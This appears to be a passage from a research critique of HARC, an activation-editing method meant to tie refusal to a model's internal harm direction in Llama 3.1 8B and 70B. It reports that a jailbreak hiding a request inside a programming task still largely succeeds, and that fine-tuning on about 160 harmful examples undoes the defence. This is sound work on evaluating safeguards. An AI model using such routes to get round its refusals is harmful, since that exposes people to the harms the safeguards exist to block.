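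The edit can help only if the model already represents the request as harmful. One of the jailbreaks hides a request inside a programming task, and the activations for these prompts had almost no component along either direction. HARC reduced this jailbreak's success rate only from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama 3.1 8B, but from 0.688 to 0.242 in the 70B version. If fraud had no component along the general harm direction, tying that direction to refusal would do little to make the model refuse the fake invoice request.

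The loss also doesn't directly make refusal depend on harm. It raises both signals on harmful requests and lowers both on harmless ones, so a model could satisfy it by strengthening each signal separately. A better test of the link would add the harm direction to a harmless request before and after training, and check whether the trained model refuses more readily. Even a strong link would cover only refusal, and needn't change how much weight the model gives to harm when choosing between two ways to do a task it has already accepted.

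Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples was enough to undo HARC. *HARC* attributes this to the method changing only the harm and refusal directions, which preserves the model's other abilities but is easier to reverse than a broader change to the activations.
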